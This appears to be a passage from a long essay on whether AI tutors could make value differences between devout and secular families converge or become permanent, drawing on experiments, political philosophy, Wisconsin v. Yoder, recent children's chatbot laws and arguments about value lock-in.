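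Researchers would have to look at what pupils choose without the AI to tell whether they share values or only wording. Suppose the town's pupils all write about obedience with one assistant, and their essays begin to sound alike. If devout and secular pupils still disagree as much as before about what to do when a grandmother's request clashes with a friend's party, only their wording has converged. If they now make similar choices, and still do after months without the assistant, their values have probably converged too. The researchers would also need to compare them with similar pupils who never used the assistant, because groups can converge for other reasons, as the Reddit camps did before ChatGPT.

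The closest direct evidence that sharing an AI brings people together comes from an experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. People who leaned opposite ways on a decision ended up closer after discussing it with the same AI. They made real choices, such as how to share money, so they converged in what they did and not just in what they said. But they chose soon after the discussion, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

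### When models learn from people who learned from models

The discussion so far has assumed that the shared AI's position is fixed. In reality, companies keep retraining their models on what people write, and those people have already read what earlier models wrote. Guilbeault and colleagues describe AI as both reflecting and changing culture. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when these two processes feed into each other.

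Suppose many pupils tell an assistant that loyalty matters more than honesty. Its maker trains the next version on such conversations, which makes it a little more likely to express the same view. The pupils take this as independent support and become more confident, although the assistant is partly repeating what pupils told it. The following version is then trained on their more confident statements.

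Qiu and colleagues model this as a group of people trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults one AI, which learns from everyone. The outcome depends on the product of three quantities: the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and the weight each person gives the AI's. The group finds the right answer if the product is below 1, but becomes more and more certain of a wrong one if it is above 1. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 10 percent. A large population is not necessarily past the threshold, because people may give less weight to each voice as the group grows.

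The question in the model has a correct answer, but questions about loyalty and honesty may not. The model is therefore better evidence that a feedback loop could make a group overconfident about a value than that the group would choose the wrong value.

In a simulation closer to questions of value, Qiu and colleagues had 100 AI agents play people with views on four contested subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, the agents consulted an AI "authority" that had read all their views, and then updated their own. On all four subjects, they converged near one end of the range of opinion. On one, their average moved from near the middle to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The blending model predicts that a group taught its own average would stay in the middle. But the researchers used the same small model for the agents and the authority,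 and the agents had no parents, friends or new evidence, so the drift to the extremes may come from that model's tendencies.

For real-world data, Qiu and colleagues used nearly 840,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on those about morality, politics or religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, it also turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

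Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they do not know why variety dropped. A new version might attract different tasks. The measure also counts the concepts people mention, so two users who argue opposite sides of abortion could look alike, and a drop in variety does not show that users agree about values.

They also point out that personalization would keep the loop but replace one large echo chamber with a small one for each user. A loop that includes everyone could bring the town's devout and secular families to the same view, right or wrong, while separate loops could make each family surer of the view it started with. The last section's partisan models, trained on feedback from mostly one party, would fall between these two cases.

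### New ideas from machines

AI can average and repeat what people already believe, but Han and colleagues note that it can also introduce new cultural variants, as when the program AlphaGo played moves that seemed alien to the human tradition of Go. Such a variant matters across generations only if people learn it and keep passing it on after the machine is gone.

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran an experiment with 1,155 people. Each person chose a path through a network of points, where the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach much larger rewards. The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five "generations" of eight players. After the first generation, players learned by watching someone from the generation before. In half of the populations, three of the first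 eight players were machines that had already found the best strategy.

Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 populations that began with machines, people in every later generation learned it, although only the first of those generations could watch a machine. Between 30 and 50 percent of the players in each generation could also describe the strategy in words, so many of them understood what they were copying.

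Values may spread less easily this way. Players could see the average scores of five players from the previous generation, and 87 percent chose to learn from the top scorer. In simulations, Brinkmann and colleagues found that a good strategy did not last when people could not tell who was doing well. An AI might convince the secular girl of a duty that nobody in her town had thought of, but no score would show her friends that she was right. She would have to persuade them, or they would have to hear it from the AI themselves.

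New ideas do not necessarily make people more varied. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a study of 52,000 chess players by Riedl and Bogert, in which AI feedback improved individuals' play but the players also converged on similar openings. If one assistant taught every child in a town the same new value, the children would differ more from their parents without differing more from one another.

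Yet a common source can also leave groups further apart. All 15 of the populations that began with machines had access to the same strategy, but six of them lost it. With only eight players in a generation, a few poor learners could stop the strategy from being passed on. A small religious community could lose a new value in the same way while the larger society around it kept that value.

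## Pluralism and who may choose a child's AI

Suppose AI tutors kept the town's devout and secular families 40 points apart for three generations. A survey could measure the gap, but not whether anyone was worse off because of it. The gap ratio would be 1 whether the devout great-grandchildren had considered the secular case and kept their faith or had never heard it.

Pluralism, in which people with different values live together on terms they can accept, does not require their differences to disappear. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that lasting disagreement about how to live is the normal result of people reasoning freely, and that only oppressive state power could end it. If he was right, a lasting difference is a loss mainly when children had no real chance to reconsider their values, or when the groups can no longer share courts and elections. Research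 on religious schools suggests that separate teaching does not usually make people intolerant. It is harder to observe whether a child had a real chance to reconsider, and an AI tutor could affect that chance every day.

### Different groups and different views

A town can contain many outlooks while each child meets only one. The own-group share h from the section on peers lets us roughly compare the variety in the town with the variety a child meets. If a share 1 − h of a child's outside influences comes from the other group, the average view she meets differs from her own group's average by (1 − h) × the gap between the groups. The table shows this distance over three generations, with τ at 0.3. It ignores differences within each group.

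| How children mix | Distance of the views they meet, now | Gap after three generations | Distance after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully (h = 0.5) | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h = 0.7 | 12 | 8 | 2.3 |
| h = 0.7, with a shared AI at 50 as half of all outside influence | 16 | 3 | 1.4 |
| h = 0.9 | 4 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Not at all (h = 1) | 0 | 40 | 0 |

Sealed groups preserve the town's variety, but no child benefits from it. A shared AI at first exposes a devout child to views that few people around her hold. But it also helps bring the groups' views closer together, so after three generations children meet less variety than they would have without it. In this example, a town that mixes little ends up offering its children slightly more variety than one that mixes a good deal, which is an argument for some separation even if one cares only about what each child gets to hear.

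### The case for letting groups differ

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He wanted the state to require education and to help poor families pay for it, but to run schools only as one experiment among many. A general assistant that gives every child the same moral advice would have worried him for the same reason, even if a company ran it instead of a government.

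Mill valued variety partly because it helps individuals develop. Later writers defended groups that care little for individuality. The political theorist William Galston argues in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) that a liberal state should leave people wide freedom to live by their own understanding of what gives life value, and to raise their children accordingly. But he adds that a group's members must have a meaningful chance to leave, so they need to know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be free of anything like brainwashing, and have the skills to live somewhere else.

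Chandran Kukathas goes further in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), which compares a good society to a sea with many islands, none of which rules the others. People may leave their community, even if leaving is hard, but the state does not force communities to be liberal. Some communities will then raise children in ways that most people dislike. Kukathas accepts this because he thinks a government strong enough to prevent it would be more dangerous.

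Another argument for pluralism comes from cultural evolution and has little to do with rights. If one group's way of life turns out badly, people may still be able to copy another's. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, as a buffer against failures that spread. He proposes citizen assemblies with binding power over AI that affects culture, and would let communities opt out of rules that conflict with their values. The comparison with biodiversity is only an analogy, and a community's right to opt out does not help a child who disagrees with the community.

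Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the idea with a formal model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They simulated people who learn a skill by copying the best performer they can find. Most learners fall short of that person, but results vary, and occasionally someone does better and becomes the one others copy. AI brings learners closer to the person they copy and makes their results more alike. Someone who uses it as a "complement" asks for suggestions but does most of the work. In the main comparison, this cuts the average learning error by 20 percent and the spread of results by 5 percent. Someone who uses it as a "substitute" lets it produce most of the work, which cuts both by 50 percent.

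In an example with invented numbers, 100 learners copy the same person, with a typical error of 4 points and a spread of 1. Under the paper's formulas, the best learner ends up 1.2 points above the person they copied. With AI as a complement, the typical error falls to 3.2 and the best learner ends up 1.7 points above that person. With AI as a substitute, the typical error falls to 2, but the best learner ends up only 0.6 points above. Most people are better off with the substitute today, but the next generation has less to build on. In the simulations of Zhong and colleagues, groups that used AI as a substitute led at first, but groups that used it as a complement overtook them after 18 rounds of learning.

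People who copy whoever is doing well will choose the substitute, so it takes over in a population where everyone mixes. Zhong and colleagues find that the complement can survive when groups compete and the boundaries between them are strong. Separate communities can therefore benefit outsiders too, since a group that kept its children writing their own essays might preserve a habit that everyone else had dropped.

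Like the players in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, people in this model can see who is doing best, which is rarely possible with values. The argument is therefore most convincing for customs whose results people eventually notice, such as ways of settling disputes or caring for the old. Progress in the model also comes from variety among the members of a group, which a community would lack if its children all learned from one strict tutor, even if it kept its boundaries.

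### The case for mixing

In *Democratic Education* (1987), Amy Gutmann argues that parents, citizens and professional teachers should share authority over children's education, because children are both members of families and future citizens. She limits that authority with a principle she calls nonrepression, under which neither the state nor any group within it may use education to stop children from thinking rationally about different ideas of a good life and a good society. A parent who told an AI tutor never to discuss other religions would break this principle, as would a government whose national tutor presented only the government's view.

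Rawls asks for less. He wants children to learn their constitutional rights, including that leaving a religion is not a crime, and to acquire the habits needed for fair cooperation. He does not want schools to teach them that a self-chosen life is best, since many reasonable people reject that. The devout boy's tutor could therefore teach that obedience comes first, provided the boy also learned that the law would protect him if he stopped believing it.

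In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg describes rights that a child cannot use until she is an adult but that others can violate now. A ten-year-old cannot choose a career or a faith as an adult would, but an upbringing that prepares her for only one kind of life makes that choice for her. Feinberg thinks she should reach adulthood with as many options open as possible.

Defenders of difference reply that no upbringing is neutral. A girl who spends ten years learning the violin has fewer hours for Arabic, and a girl raised to keep every option open may never learn what it is like to belong to something. The philosopher Claudia Mills argued similarly in 2003 that sampling many activities can be worth less than real immersion in a few. Galston adds that an examined, self-directed life is itself a contested ideal, so a state that requires it is taking sides. If general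 AI assistants do lean towards individual choice in family matters, the default is not neutral either, and parents who replace it with their own outlook are not taking a neutral influence away from their child.

Critics reply that a right to leave means little to someone who cannot use it. In 2002 the political theorist Susan Moller Okin pointed out that girls in traditional communities often have less schooling, marry earlier and learn from childhood that leaving is unthinkable. Kukathas's model works best for adults, who can at least try to leave. A ten-year-old didn't choose her community, and if her only tutor tells her that there is no other way to live, Galston's conditions aren't met either.

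Galston, Gutmann, Rawls and Feinberg could all accept that a child should know that other ways of life exist and that the law lets her choose one. Among the writers discussed here, only Kukathas would refuse to let the state require that she know this. The two sides still disagree over whether she should learn to question her own upbringing.

### Wisconsin v. Yoder

The American case that both sides cite, *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), began when Wisconsin courts fined three Amish and Mennonite fathers five dollars each. State law required school until 16, but the fathers had withdrawn their children, aged 14 and 15, after eighth grade. They believed high school would draw the children into worldly values and endanger both the children's salvation and their own. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that one or two more years of school would do little for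 children who were going to live in an Amish community, where they learned farming and housekeeping by doing them. He also wrote that the Amish had supported themselves and obeyed the law for centuries.

That reasoning depends on the children staying. Most Amish children do, but Feinberg is concerned about those who might not. Burger wrote that there was no evidence that people who left the Amish became a burden on society. This is a low standard for an open future, since someone can hold a job and still regret never having had the chance to become a doctor.

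Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked two of the three children for their views. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her from attending high school, so Douglas agreed with the Court about her father. He wanted the lower court to hear from the other two, since a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might have to break with the Amish tradition. Burger replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed they were acting against their children's wishes.

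AI weakens Douglas's safeguard because asking a 14-year-old what she wants tells a judge something only if her answer could have been different. Frieda Yoder and the other two children had finished eight years of public school, so they had met outsiders and heard other views. A girl whose tutor had answered her every doubt from one standpoint since she was five might sincerely give the same testimony. Justice Byron White, who agreed with the result, wrote that it would have been a very different case if the parents had kept their children out of school altogether. A family that combined homeschooling with a closed AI tutor would be closer to that case than to the one the Court decided.

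The comparison can also favor parents. The Amish children gave up two years of school, but a good religious AI tutor could prepare a child to earn a living outside her community. The remaining question is what she knows about other ways of life and whether she can imagine living one herself.

### Three policies for a child's tutor

The simplest policy is to let parents set the tutor's values, as they already choose churches and bedtime stories. This keeps a company or a majority from imposing its outlook on minorities, and Galston and Kukathas would both start with this policy. It also leaves the decision to people who know the child and usually love her. But a controlling parent could use the tutor to isolate a child, for example by telling it to report her doubts, describe outsiders as wicked or deny that anyone has ever left her community. Human teachers sometimes refuse or quietly ignore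 such instructions, but a tutor that reliably does what it is told would follow them.

A second policy is to require every tutor to expose children to other views. Mill proposed something similar for public examinations. He wanted them to stick to facts, so that on religion and politics a child would have to know which opinions people hold and on what grounds, without having to agree. An AI tutor might likewise be required, when the devout boy asks why some people don't pray, to give an answer that those people would recognize as their own. This would protect knowledge of alternatives, which both sides value, and leave the tutor free to add that the boy's family disagrees.

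Governments could abuse this power more easily than the rule suggests. Someone has to decide which views count as alternatives, and a ministry could choose the ones it likes and call the selection balanced. Required exposure could also provoke a backlash like the one that followed the ban on German in Ohio and Indiana, and in the United States it could face a legal challenge. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court relied heavily on *Yoder* in ruling for religious parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. That case concerned public schools, but a state would presumably find it harder to defend requiring such material in a family's own tutor.

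Mill would also have found a tutor's summary of other views insufficient, because he thought people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. An AI tutor can explain why a Muslim family fasts, but it has no experience of fasting. Regular video calls between classes in different communities would expose children to other views better, and would also lower h, which a paragraph from an AI would not.

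Under the third policy, control passes to the child as she grows up. Parents might choose everything for a 10-year-old, let a 13-year-old read the instructions they wrote, and let a 16-year-old change them. Of the policies, this one is closest to the views of Feinberg and Douglas. The exact ages are arbitrary, but waiting until 18 would be risky, because most attitudes settle by early adulthood.

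Children can also misuse control, and companies can exploit it. More than half of the adults in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment picked the affirming AI when free to choose, and a 16-year-old might swap her parents' tutor for one that mostly tells her she is right. Companies would have a strong incentive to advertise to her on the day she got the choice. Strict parents could also take the tutor away the week before, or put pressure on a child who changes its settings. And if she has used the tutor since she was small, her choice at 16 will partly reflect what it taught her.

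A mixture of these policies seems to lose less than any one alone. Parents would choose the outlook of a young child's tutor, but every tutor would have to meet a minimum standard: it may not deny that other people live differently, it must tell the child when it is declining to answer, and it must help her if she is in danger. By her early teens, she could see who had instructed it and how. The devout parents could still teach that obedience comes first. This mixture would not satisfy Kukathas, who would object to anyone enforcing the minimum, or Gutmann, who wants children to practice deliberation as well as know that other views exist.

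### What the law covers

The newest rules for children's chatbots deal with safety and emotional dependence, and few address values. By July 2026, 12 American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The two most comprehensive laws, in California and New York, have both passed since the summer, and their new rules for children don't apply yet.

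California's governor signed Adam's Law on September 10, and most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect that to include some general-purpose assistants. Under the statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, a child's chatbot must by default not use earlier conversations in later ones and must limit use to two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively or encouraging her to rely on it for emotional support.

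Adam's Law requires companies to assess physical, financial and psychological harms, as well as harms involving privacy and discrimination, but it doesn't address which values a chatbot conveys. Its parental controls cover time, features and memory, so it neither gives parents a right to choose a tutor's outlook nor forbids them to. The requirements loosen slightly when a child turns 16, after which companies no longer have to let parents block access and the rules on memory are less strict.

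New York comes closer to regulating values. Its governor signed a law on October 28 that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) contains the text, which covers almost any AI that holds ongoing conversations. With minors, such an AI may not express "personal opinions", claim or imply the role of an authority figure, flatter, or use personal matters that the child mentioned in an earlier session. The law makes no exception for parents who consent.

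These rules concern how an AI presents a value more than which value it presents. A tutor that told the devout boy "I think you should obey your father" would seem to break the law, while one that said "your church teaches children to obey their fathers" would seem to comply. The rules exempt an AI that helps only with research or technical tasks and cannot discuss anything else. This exemption might cover a tutor that teaches fractions and refuses all other questions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. The Business Council similarly complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would cover educational tools.

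Congress has been slower to act. The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 in June. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that the bill would require parental controls for AI chatbots and let states keep stricter laws. A Senate committee later advanced its own bills, and Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reports that the chambers were still divided in October. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) favors parental controls over age checks and bans. This debate is about harm, and neither side has said much about parents who want to control a chatbot's morals.

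The European Union's AI Act forbids AI that exploits a child's age to distort her behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm, a much higher bar than slowly shaping her outlook. Newer plans are still proposals. The European Commission presented the EU Kids Act in September, and commissioner Henna Virkkunen said it would stop chatbots from acting as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Parliament and member governments have yet to agree to. It relies heavily on the EU Kids Act, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

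China's rules on AI companions took effect on July 15. They ban virtual romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that they also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers may not aim to replace social contact or control users' psychology. Learning tools are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. China regulates values through a separate "core socialist values" requirement, which is the uniform teaching Mill feared and gives parents no say.

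The American laws could still change how AI affects the gap between groups. If the secular girl lived in California, her tutor would by default stop drawing on months of her remarks from next July, and in New York it would have to stop in January. It could still adapt to what she said within one conversation, as the systems in Timoneda's tests did. The devout parents' written instructions come from them rather than from what the boy has told the tutor, and neither law appears to forbid these instructions or to require that he ever be allowed to read them.

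## Whether divided values could become permanent

Laws like California's and New York's might change how fast the gap between the town's devout and secular families closes. In the blending model, any steady contact between the groups closes it eventually, but when only a twentieth of children's outside influences come from the other group, the 40-point gap takes about a thousand years to fall below 4 points.

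### Slow convergence and lock-in

Someone who watched for three generations could not tell a very slowly closing gap in values from a permanent one. The two differ in how likely later generations are to change things. *Here Are The Pathways* defines lock-in loosely as some feature of the world, typically a harmful element of culture, staying stable for centuries or longer. A gap that takes a thousand years to close might qualify, even though it shrinks the whole time.

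*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, uses a stricter definition, under which a feature becomes locked in when its long-run outcome, uncertain until then, narrows to a much smaller set of possibilities. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.) The philosopher William MacAskill prefers this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), but notes that it has no sharp boundary. He also thinks that being unable to change is the wrong test, because in some of the cases he considers central, people with power could change their society but never choose to.

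In the blending model, half of the town's gap would survive a thousand years, or about 33 generations, only if the gap ratio λ stayed near 0.98. With parents' weight at 0.3, this means that only 1.5 percent of a child's outside influences could come from the other group. In the earlier example of 20 hours a week with people outside the family, that is 18 minutes. The isolation would also have to hold in every generation, because a single generation of full mixing would cut the gap from 40 points to 12.

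### One outlook everywhere, or many side by side

Much of the writing on lock-in is about one set of values prevailing everywhere. Finnveden and colleagues use the term "global value lock-in" for a world where all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any others. The simplest route to this is a single dominant government or alliance. A single AI used by everyone might also lead to it, if the AI kept learning from people who had learned from it.

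Tutors that follow parents' instructions would instead lead to many groups that each stop changing. That outcome requires that no group can conquer, absorb or persuade the others. MacAskill describes one way this could happen, which he calls defense-dominance. If holding territory is much easier than taking it, even weak groups can keep what they have indefinitely. He is thinking of countries and, eventually, star systems. A religious community in an ordinary town lacks this protection because it depends on a government that could withdraw its support.

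### Shlegeris's argument

Buck Shlegeris made the best-known case for the second outcome in 2025. He named several possible disasters and assumed that none of them happens. In his scenario, AIs broadly do what people want and do not take over. Power stays spread among people roughly as it is today. Governments distribute the wealth AI creates, so nobody has to work to survive. No central authority decides how much of the outside world people must be exposed to, so something like current American norms continues, including wide freedom to homeschool.

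Even then, he argues, AI makes the culture outside a community more threatening and makes it easy to isolate from that culture, because people no longer need the wider society for an income. Many of them care more about keeping their core beliefs than about testing them. If medicine also ends aging, the people who set a community's rules never have to hand over power. He imagines a Christian homeschool group in the year 3000 that still teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. He offers no data and says he is not confident that things will go this way.

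His examples are mostly Christian, but none of the premises depends on Christianity. A secular commune could have its AI screen out missionaries, and a nationalist movement could raise children on novels about the nation's glory. MacAskill suggests that people could come under social pressure to make their disgust at racist or communist views unshakable. If a very capable AI concluded that their daughter should join a church, many of the town's secular parents would look for a different AI. Unlike the devout parents, though, they want her to question authority, and a tutor that hid religious arguments from her would defeat that purpose.

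### A more threatening outside world

Shlegeris expects AI to produce far more engrossing entertainment, and social movements that test new versions of their message faster than people could. He also expects manipulation to be tailored to individuals. People already study the very rich to get their money, and once AI labor is cheap enough, it will be worth studying everyone this way. Parents who wanted to keep their children away from these influences would then be right about the danger.

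The persuasion experiments give this premise only limited support, because they measured opinions rather than lasting values. Far stronger systems might do more, but a family could then use its own AI to block scams and manipulation without blocking its neighbors, much as people filter spam without giving up email.

The two kinds of filtering are hard to separate. In the online discussion of the essay, one participant argued that shielding a child from a dishonest chatbot that tries to get her money is structurally no different from shielding her from an honest one that would change her beliefs. Parents could reasonably want an AI to watch over both conversations, and devout parents may sincerely consider a persuasive argument against God the greater danger.

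Another part of this premise seems stronger because it does not depend on manipulation. Small communities currently have too few talented writers and filmmakers to hold their members' attention, so their children watch what everyone else watches. Shlegeris thinks this shortage keeps society from splintering further. If AI ended the shortage, the devout boy might ignore mainstream films simply because he preferred his community's films.

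### Cheap isolation and honest machines

AI could make it easier for parents to pass on their values, as earlier sections covered. Shlegeris adds that it could also block outside ideas that now reach children. An AI could write ten thousand engaging novels that reflect a family's values, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives.

Some readers replied that leading companies' rules for their models would prevent this, because the rules call for objectivity. Another reader thought the rules would allow most of it, and read the spirit of OpenAI's as letting Christian parents teach their children that the Earth is young. Both were partly right. The rules described earlier let a school's tutor avoid a subject, but Anthropic's don't let it hide that it is doing so. A child can then find out that a subject is being avoided, which only helps if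 the child has somewhere else to ask. A community could also run an open model, which would follow its instructions whether or not a company allowed them.

A more hopeful reader expected most people to talk to an honest AI at some point, out of curiosity or by accident. The reader guessed that no company will sell a chatbot that stops its users from ever talking to another one. If the honest AI cared about people's welfare and thought they were in a bad situation, it could keep in touch until it had talked everything through with them. The reader was not very confident, and accepted that the outcome depends on how far a community can legally go in blocking such conversations.

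This reply works better for adults than for children, because a 30-year-old can buy another phone, while a ten-year-old's parents may lawfully control every device in the house. The reply also assumes that people want honesty from an AI. Many believers would knowingly choose a chatbot that left their faith intact over one that would end it, and without a ban some company would presumably sell them one.

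Shlegeris agreed that it is unclear whether governments and companies would let things go this far, but thought his scenario followed fairly directly from how the United States already treats homeschooling. A skeptical reader was not surprised that America allows homeschooling, but would be surprised if it became widespread enough to fracture society. Shlegeris thought the alternative, mandating how people should reflect and change their minds, was illiberal. But a narrower rule, that no tutor may deny that other people live differently, would make his assumption about exposure false without telling anyone what to conclude.

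### Income without the wider society

Children from closed communities are often at a disadvantage later because they lack qualifications and contacts and do not know how outside institutions work. Parents who worry about this have a reason to let some of the outside world in. Shlegeris argues that parents would lose this reason if nobody needed a job and an AI could handle any dealings with outsiders.

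But an income that does not depend on work would also make it easier to leave a strict community. At present, a young woman who leaves may have no savings and no way to earn a living. With a guaranteed income, she could rent a room. Paying each adult directly would help those who wanted to leave, but paying households or the community itself would let the community's leaders withhold the money.

Money is also only one of the things that keep people in their communities. A woman who leaves may find that her mother refuses to speak to her, or lose the only friends she has ever had, and a guaranteed income cannot replace them. Young people would also still have reasons to look outside their community, including romance, status and adventure. A guaranteed income therefore removes one pressure to mix with outsiders and one obstacle to leaving, and nobody knows which matters more.

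### Core beliefs and open reflection

Optimists expect reflection to dissolve most closed communities. They think that believers who considered all the evidence and arguments would want their beliefs to follow reason, and that most would eventually reach similar views. Shlegeris thinks these optimists assume other people are like them. When an AI's analysis contradicts a core belief, he expects most people to give up the AI rather than the belief. In his example, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. It answers that members will become more faithful if they use AI to defend their faith and will lose their faith if they don't. It then recommends filters, monitoring and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt.

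His example of belief in a young Earth makes the problem look easier than it is, because that belief is about a fact. A child who learns some geology may give it up and still think that obedience comes first. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that much moral disagreement comes from factual disagreement and clear errors of reasoning, which AI could help to resolve. But they doubt that this would lead people to agree on what ultimately matters.

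One reason they give is that people who do reflect may accept only reflection that leaves certain starting points unquestioned, such as a religion, environmentalism or the priority of human interests. Politicians do something similar when they choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Another is that some people may see the person they would become after long reflection as an unwelcome stranger and ignore that person's advice.

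Even open-minded reflection might make people's values diverge. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten meters in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. On this view, people agree today partly because they have reflected so little.

History is weaker evidence that values converge than it seems. Societies have often adopted their neighbors' values because being different put them at a disadvantage. The Mormon church had defended polygamy as a religious practice, but after heavy pressure from the American government, the church's president announced a revelation in 1890 that ended it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If moral agreement largely comes from such pressure, a community that no longer needs outsiders would lose one of the main reasons to adopt their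 values.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also considered whether convergence depends on moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks. If moral realism is false, people who start from different values have little reason to converge. Even if it is true, the correct answers may seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them, or avoid learning them.

But their standard is far higher than the town needs. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to create an almost ideal future, even about which kinds of experience are most valuable. Devout and secular families could fail that test completely and still move from 40 points apart to 10. Conlon and Schwardmann found partial convergence of this kind on individual decisions. So reflection might well narrow differences where people allow it, and Shlegeris's claim that many would not allow it is the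 more important one. His claim is plausible, but he bases it on his impression of people, not on a study.

### Longer lives

MacAskill says that death limits how long values persist. He cites the physicist Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and are replaced by newer ones with better views, and suggests that moral progress may work the same way. Because most attitudes settle by early adulthood, a society's attitudes change largely as new people replace old ones.

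Longer lives could make this change much slower. Suppose a devout community of constant size averages 70 on the obedience scale, and everyone born from now on settles at 60. If people live for 80 years, the average falls to about 66 after 30 years. If they live for 1,000 years, it falls only to 69.7, because hardly anyone has been replaced.

The example changes if the community keeps having children. If each couple has five children and nobody dies, the young make up about 70 percent of the community within one generation. The elders could then stay in charge only if the rules let them. Shlegeris thinks society as a whole might plausibly adopt such a rule, allowing only people who were alive when AI transformed the world to vote, because power would otherwise go to whoever had the most descendants. Members of closed communities who were alive at the time might then remain an important voting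 bloc forever.

Long lives also give people more time to change their minds. Suppose a believer has a 1 percent chance each year of abandoning the faith. About 45 percent of believers would leave over 60 adult years, and almost all would leave over a thousand. For half of today's elders to keep their faith until about the year 3000, the yearly chance would have to be no more than about one in 1,400. The true chance would probably fall over time, since the least committed would leave early. Existing research on attitude stability covers decades at most, so it provides little evidence of how people would behave over centuries.

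Evidence from politics is mixed too. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that ending aging would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, which suggests that most dictators lose power for other reasons.

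### What ended past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues list those other reasons to show that past instability doesn't prove institutions must always change. Hitler planned a thousand-year Reich, but foreign armies ended it after 12 years. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. New technology changes which ideas spread, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Some regimes fall to rebellions, often because soldiers or police stop defending them.

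They apply the list to governments. The table shows how it would apply to a closed community of families, and separates what an AI tutor could do from what else would be needed to make divided values permanent.

| Source of change | In a closed community | What an AI tutor changes | What else permanence requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside force | The state enforces schooling or child-protection laws | Nothing | Legal protection that no later government can repeal |
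| Outsiders who do better | Children see that other people are happy | It can hide or reinterpret much of this | Control over every other source of information |
| Aging and death | Heirs relax the founders' rules | It keeps the founders' instructions, but not the founders | Far longer lives, or heirs who never edit the instructions |
| New technology | New media and new choices arrive | It can help adults respond | An end to major inventions, or the power to keep them out |
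| Rebellion and leaving | Children doubt, teachers help them, adults go | It can replace teachers and report doubts | Power to hold adults, or to choose what they will want |

AI tutors have the most effect on what information people receive and who teaches them. Communities have depended on the loyalty of human teachers, much as past regimes depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot. A community that replaces those teachers with AI tutors no longer depends on their loyalty.

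The tutor also reduces a slower kind of change, in which each generation passes on the founders' views slightly differently. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about dilemmas they never faced. An AI that had spent years learning a great-grandmother's views could answer such questions for her. Copies in several places could preserve the AI without errors, and an institution could restart the original to check whether newer versions had drifted. Saving a page of instructions would not be enough, because companies replace their models and a new model may read the same page differently. A family would have to keep the old model running as well.

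Heirs are a harder problem, because the devout boy will one day decide whether his own children use the tutor his parents set up. His parents can influence that decision by raising him to want the tutor, but they cannot make it for him. If each generation has a 95 percent chance of keeping the tutor unchanged, the chance that it stays unchanged through 33 generations is 18 percent.

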